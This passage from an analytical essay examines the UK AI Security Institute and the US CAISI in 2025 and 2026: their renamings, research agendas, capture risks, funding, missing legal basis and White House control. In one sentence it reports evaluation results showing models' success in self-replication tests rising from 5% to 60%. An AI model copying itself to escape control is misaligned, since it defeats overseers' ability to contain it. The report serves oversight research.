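In 2026 CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with a 29 September executive order that made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page repeats the June 2025 mission almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

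### Whether the work changed

In May 2025, three months after its renaming, Britain's AI Security Institute published *Our Research Agenda*, which divides risks into six areas: cyber misuse, science that could serve weapons as well as medicine, crime, autonomous systems, the resilience of society, and AI's influence over people. Crime was new as a separate area, while the other five largely continued earlier work, and the agenda did not include bias.

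The institute also explained how it had chosen these areas, much as Araujo and colleagues had recommended. It favoured risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced AI particularly worsens, and that a government research body is best placed to reduce. Bias can be widespread, but much simpler systems than frontier models also discriminate, and researchers can detect it without secret knowledge. Leaving it out was therefore defensible by these criteria, although Kyle's account of the institute's history was untenable.

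Research on bias had also faded well before Kyle's speech. When the institute published the careers experiment in February 2024, it already planned to concentrate on how AI affects people's psychology and beliefs. By October 2024, before it was renamed, the institute was describing its work on society in terms of manipulation and whether a model's advice was safe and beneficial. The titles listed in the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* include no further study of bias in the year between the careers experiment and the renaming. The 2025 agenda includes career advice again, but the focus is on whether the advice improves or harms users' wellbeing.

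So Bhatti was nearly right that the new name changed little, but Birtwistle was right that something had been lost. Before February 2025, the institute's researchers could have resumed work on bias whenever they thought it worthwhile. A minister then changed the remit simply by giving a speech, and after that they would have had to contradict the minister to resume the work.

The AI Security Institute continued other research on social harms. In September 2025 it published a large study of whether chatbots inform or mislead voters, and in December its research on how AI persuades people appeared in the journal *Science*. In 2026 it published work on fraud, productivity at work and flattery by chatbots. It also gave plenty of attention to loss of control. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, models' success rate in its self-replication tests had risen from 5% to 60%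 in two years, although no model had yet tried to copy itself spontaneously. By February 2026 a grant programme for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, had raised £27 million and chosen its first 60 projects.

This record counts against part of Rachovitsa's criticism. In November 2025 she wrote that both the British and American bodies now focused only on security, and that the British agenda seemed to leave little room for societal resilience and human influence. Yet those are two of the agenda's six areas, and the AI Security Institute still listed both among its research areas in November 2026. Rachovitsa's criticism of changes in vocabulary was better supported. She found that the British institute had removed phrases such as "unequal outcomes" and "public accountability" from its public materials, and that NIST had told its partner scientists to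 drop "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. Such instructions can affect which specialists apply to work with an institute, and so eventually what it can study.

The American institute had published few evaluations before its first renaming, so there is less to compare. Its two joint reports with Britain in late 2024 covered subjects well within Lutnick's instructions, and neither was about bias. The work after June 2025 differs more in whose models it covers than in its subjects. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, and the following month it joined the British institute in testing the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. They found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models.

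Britain was moving the same way, since Kyle had told the institute to test models "wherever they come from". In July 2026 the institute estimated that recent models with openly published weights, including the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber abilities, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Such findings serve both safety and national competition, because they help a government judge how soon hackers will be able to download a model with dangerous abilities and how far its own companies are ahead of China's.

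The change in language met more resistance abroad. According to Rachovitsa, the United States and Britain proposed a new name for the international network of institutes, and the other members rejected it. The director of South Korea's institute said that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear". The United States also stayed out of the network's second and third joint testing exercises, while Britain helped lead them. But by February 2026 the group had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and it met under that name in Seoul in July to continue developing good practice in evaluation.

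## Independence, funding and legal basis

An AI safety institute depends on companies for access to their new models and on the government of the day for its remit and leaders, and either could interfere with its work. Protection against one may not help against the other. If Parliament gave the UK AISI a legal right to test models, its staff would have less reason to please the companies, but a minister could still tell them which risks to ignore. A fixed remit and a guaranteed budget would restrain the minister but would not stop a company from withholding its next model.

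### The capture argument

Regulatory capture occurs when a public body comes to serve the industry it is meant to oversee. The institutes are not regulators, but something similar could happen to them. Much of an institute's value lies in testing models before release, but it has no legal right to access them. A company that dislikes a published finding, or a request for more time before a launch, can decline to share its next model. Staff therefore have a reason to avoid offending companies, and might soften a report, delay it, or put off work on an awkward subject. This could happen without corruption, because a sensible official could decide, perhaps correctly, that access to the next five models is worth more to the public than one blunt report on the present one.

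The companies also have something to lose if Reich is right that government testing protects their reputations. But refusing access does them little harm if nobody hears of it, and the governance researcher Tony Rost (2026) pointed out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that no rule requires the UK AISI to tell Parliament or the public about a refusal.

Araujo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the institutes' close relationship with industry had been productive but might affect their impartiality. Many of the evaluators interviewed by the Ada Lovelace Institute went further and thought that current testing practice suited companies better than it suited the public or regulators. But the Ada Lovelace Institute's explanation concerned testing inside the companies, where commercial incentives favour tests of performance and of faults that could embarrass the firm. A safety institute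 that borrows the companies' methods might also adopt their priorities, but the interviews did not establish that either government institute had done so.

### Shared staff and outside money

The institutes have recruited senior people from the companies whose models they test. According to the UK's AI Security Institute, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Its chair, Hogarth, is a technology investor. Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety at the US institute, once led work on model alignment at OpenAI.

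The British science department had almost no frontier AI expertise of its own in 2023, and it is hard to see how a government could have found experts outside a few laboratories. But staff who learned the subject in the same laboratories may share assumptions about which dangers matter and how much testing is enough, and some may hope to go back. A waiting period before officials could take industry jobs would help with this conflict of interest, but not with the shared assumptions. It would also make recruitment harder for bodies that already struggle to match the companies' pay.

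Some American staff cost the government nothing. Reich explained that US law lets outside organisations, often universities or foundations, pay for people who become full-time federal employees. Stanford lent him to the US AISI this way, and even as a political scientist he found the rule "rather strange". Such loans are generally made under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* relayed the complaint that these loans give wealthy donors more influence over policy. Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown professor who advised the Biden White House on AI under the act, replied that he had answered only to the president and senior White House staff, and that Trump had used the same authority to hire AI experts.

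The complaint was more about the White House than the institute, and its strength depends on who provides the funding. A university has little stake in whether a chatbot passes a test, a foundation with firm views on AI risk has more, and an AI company would have the most.

In Britain, companies help fund the institute's Alignment Project, a grant scheme for alignment research. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That was about a fifth of the money raised by then. Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also support the scheme. The grants go to outside researchers, so the companies are not paying for tests of their own models. But the funding is a second thing that companies could withdraw if the institute displeased them.

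### How much evidence of capture there is

The public record contains little direct evidence that a company has captured either institute, and some evidence against it. In the joint report of November 2024, the testers publicised a weakness in Anthropic's safeguards. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in 2026 the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and those Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable, each listed several vulnerabilities that the UK AISI had found. A captured tester would be unlikely to look for such faults. But the companies wrote those documents, and readers cannot tell what they left out. Byrne's complaint about Anthropic's redactions suggests that companies can influence what the public reads even when the tester has done its job.

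One reply to the capture argument is that companies have little to gain from capturing the institutes. A drug regulator can grant or refuse a licence worth billions, so a company has good reason to court it, but the institutes do research and approve nothing. Publication also helps, because other scientists can dispute a weak report, and anyone can use Inspect, the UK AISI's free testing software. This reply is fairly strong against the kind of capture in which an industry wins favourable decisions. It is weaker against self-censorship, because an institute without powers depends more on companies' goodwill, and other scientists cannot dispute a report it does not publish.

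### What the institutes have to spend

The institutes' founding budgets were small compared with those of established safety regulators, which the Ada Lovelace Institute estimated typically cost more than £100 million a year. Araujo and colleagues listed the UK AISI's funding as £100 million until 2030. Spread over six years, that is about £17 million a year, or a sixth of the £100 million figure for regulators. They listed the US AISI's funding for 2024/25 as $10 million, which is £7.5 million at roughly $1.33 to the pound, or about a thirteenth of that figure.

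Budget plans from the UK science department, DSIT (2025), give the British institute £66 million for 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30. The total of £306 million over five years is three times the institute's founding sum. DSIT described the later funding as enough to "maintain current operations", but it is a 9% cut before inflation, at a time when models are becoming more capable and there are more of them to test. The institute still has more than 100 technical staff, and Rachovitsa called it the only well-resourced body of its kind.

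The American institute had "around a dozen staff" in October 2024. Reich, roughly its fifth member, said it ran on "couch change" from elsewhere in the Commerce Department's budget. Its parent agency, NIST, could not make up the shortfall. The Washington Post had reported in March 2024 that tight budgets had left NIST short of people on key technology teams and with most of its buildings below acceptable standards.

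By 2026 the US body had about $15 million a year. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, explained that this combined up to $10 million appropriated by Congress for the year with half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which was to be spread over two years. Transformer reported that the UK AISI had almost six times as much funding and more than three times as many staff. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British. The two ratios are compatible, since the first appears to compare $15 million with £66 million, while the second leaves out the loan and is consistent with Britain's lower budget of £60 million.

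On these figures, the British institute's budget is three-fifths of a safety regulator's, and the American institute's is about a ninth. But regulators also license products, inspect companies and take them to court, so the comparison is better for estimating the cost of turning an institute into a regulator than for judging whether an institute can afford its present work.

IFP tried to answer the second question for CAISI by estimating the staff and computing power needed for each job the Trump administration had given the centre. It arrived at $26 million a year for a minimal version and $84 million to do everything. It called the higher figure "on par with peer organizations", though that is partly because IFP had checked its estimates against the UK AISI's staffing. The lower figure is harder to dismiss because the administration itself had asked Congress for $27 million for 2027. IFP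 noted that officials had prepared that request before the release of Mythos showed how well a model could carry out cyberattacks.

How an institute raises more money also affects its independence. IFP suggested more staff on loan, and a charitable foundation through which industry and philanthropists could support NIST's work. That would make the centre less dependent on Congress and more dependent on donors, some of whose models it might have to test. The industry levy that the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed would protect independence better, because companies could not withhold payment when they disliked a report.

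### The staff cuts of 2025

In February 2025 the US AISI seemed likely to lose most of its staff. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss as many as 500 probationary employees, who are in the first part of their federal employment. NIST had about 3,400 staff. The US AISI was especially exposed because it had made most of its appointments in 2024. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) described the institute as "gutted", and Fortune (2025) called it "effectively done for".

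The cuts in early March were much smaller. Axios (2025) reported that NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, none of them technical staff, and that 42 of the 73 worked in offices that handled semiconductor subsidies. A week later Reich said that most of the people hired under Biden were still at the institute. Kelly and a few others had left, but by choice as far as Reich knew. The February predictions were wrong about the outcome but right that the institute was vulnerable, because a general order to dismiss recent recruits could have emptied it without anybody deciding to close it.

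### Bodies without a statute

Both institutes rest on executive decisions rather than legislation, which let them open quickly. This basis also let Kyle and Lutnick change the institutes' remits in 2025 without a legislative vote.

Rost, of the Superintelligence Governance Institute in Oregon, included the lack of a statute in a broader assessment of the UK AISI. The assessment applies six tests from political theory and rates the institute on each as strong, adequate, strained or failing.

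| Criterion | Question | Rating | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Do the people affected get public reasons that they could reasonably accept? | Strained | No legislation; ministers narrowed the remit and excluded bias |
| Accountability | Can an independent forum see what happens, demand explanations and impose consequences? | Adequate | Published reports and parliamentary scrutiny, but no duty to disclose refusals of access |
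| Corrigibility | Can an outside body correct, constrain or halt the AI system? | Failing | The institute cannot demand changes or block a release |
| Non-domination | Can the people affected contest decisions? | Strained | Companies can end cooperation at any time |
| Subsidiarity | Does authority sit at the level where it works best? | Adequate | Useful but fragile cooperation with other countries |
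| Resilience | Would the arrangement hold up under stress? | Strained | No legal basis, and no body to take over if it fails |

The ratings for corrigibility and non-domination are low mainly because the companies can refuse access. A law that dealt only with access would do little to raise the ratings for legitimacy and resilience, which are low largely because the government can reverse its decisions.

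Rost, who also devised the framework, states that these grades are one analyst's judgements. Another analyst could reasonably differ, especially on whether a borderline case is adequate or strained, so the reasons in the table are more useful than the grades. One odd-looking result is that the companies' own voluntary commitments score "strained" for corrigibility, better than the institute's "failing", because a company can at least alter its own model. Rost concedes that a reviewer might mark the companies down to "failing" as well.

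Members of Congress tried to give the US institute a legal basis in 2024. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act in July, and the House Science Committee approved the AI Advancement and Reliability Act in September. Each bill would have written a version of the institute into law. Neither passed before that Congress ended in January 2025, so the new administration could reshape the institute as it liked.

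The next serious attempt was the AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee approved unanimously on 25 June 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the bill would make CAISI permanent, rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, which he then withdrew. He also withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire. According to Transformer, House rules kept the committee from authorising more than a ceiling set by the appropriations committee.

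A statute of this kind would make the centre harder to abolish and might help it recruit. According to Transformer, it would also give it some protection from political influence. That protection may be limited, because a law can establish a body and still let the president dismiss its director or keep its reports private. The Tony Blair Institute's proposed statute for Britain went further, as it was meant to make the UK AISI independent of ministers.

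The bill would also commission a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. Some legislators have discussed moving it out of the Commerce Department, because officials in a department whose main purpose is economic growth may not always want to hear about AI's dangers. More funding would not resolve this concern about capture from inside government.

### CAISSI and the White House

Events in 2026 tested the warnings about political control. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as CAISI's director. Transformer reported that the administration's hostility to Anthropic was part of the reason. His removal showed the president's power over the centre, though a critic of industry capture might also have objected to a director from Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST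 has since also served as acting director.

Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed while the administration carried out Trump's latest executive order on AI. CAISI continued testing, including joint work with Britain on Kimi K3 in July. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press found that the centre was still not publishing its research.

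On 12 October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials of the centre, by then called CAISSI, would move to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The Associated Press cited two unnamed former officials, and The Information also relied on unnamed officials, so the details are uncertain. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

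A White House official justified the new arrangement by citing poor coordination with the Commerce Department, which meant that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions about AI were made. This argument has some merit. When the administration restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models earlier in the year, CAISI had apparently tested the technology only days before, and Transformer found that the results had little influence on the outcome. Defenders of the arrangement told the Associated Press that it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The British institute benefits from similar ties, since Leung is also the prime minister's AI adviser and the institute's interim director came from GCHQ. But a centre can brief the White House without answering to it, and better coordination does not require it to stop publishing.

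Critics feared that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. If they did, the two kinds of dependence would have merged, because companies would have got through the White House what they could not get from the testers. None of the reports identified an altered finding, and the export restrictions are evidence against the view that the administration simply acted for the companies, since it was willing to hurt Anthropic. The warning about legal basis has more support, because the administration removed a director, stopped publication and reportedly changed reporting lines, all without a new law.

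The warnings about funding proved less accurate. The administration tightened its control of the centre but did not underfund it, and its 2027 budget request would have nearly doubled the centre's funding. A larger budget would pay for more tests, but outsiders cannot check whether politics has affected the results as long as the reports remain private.
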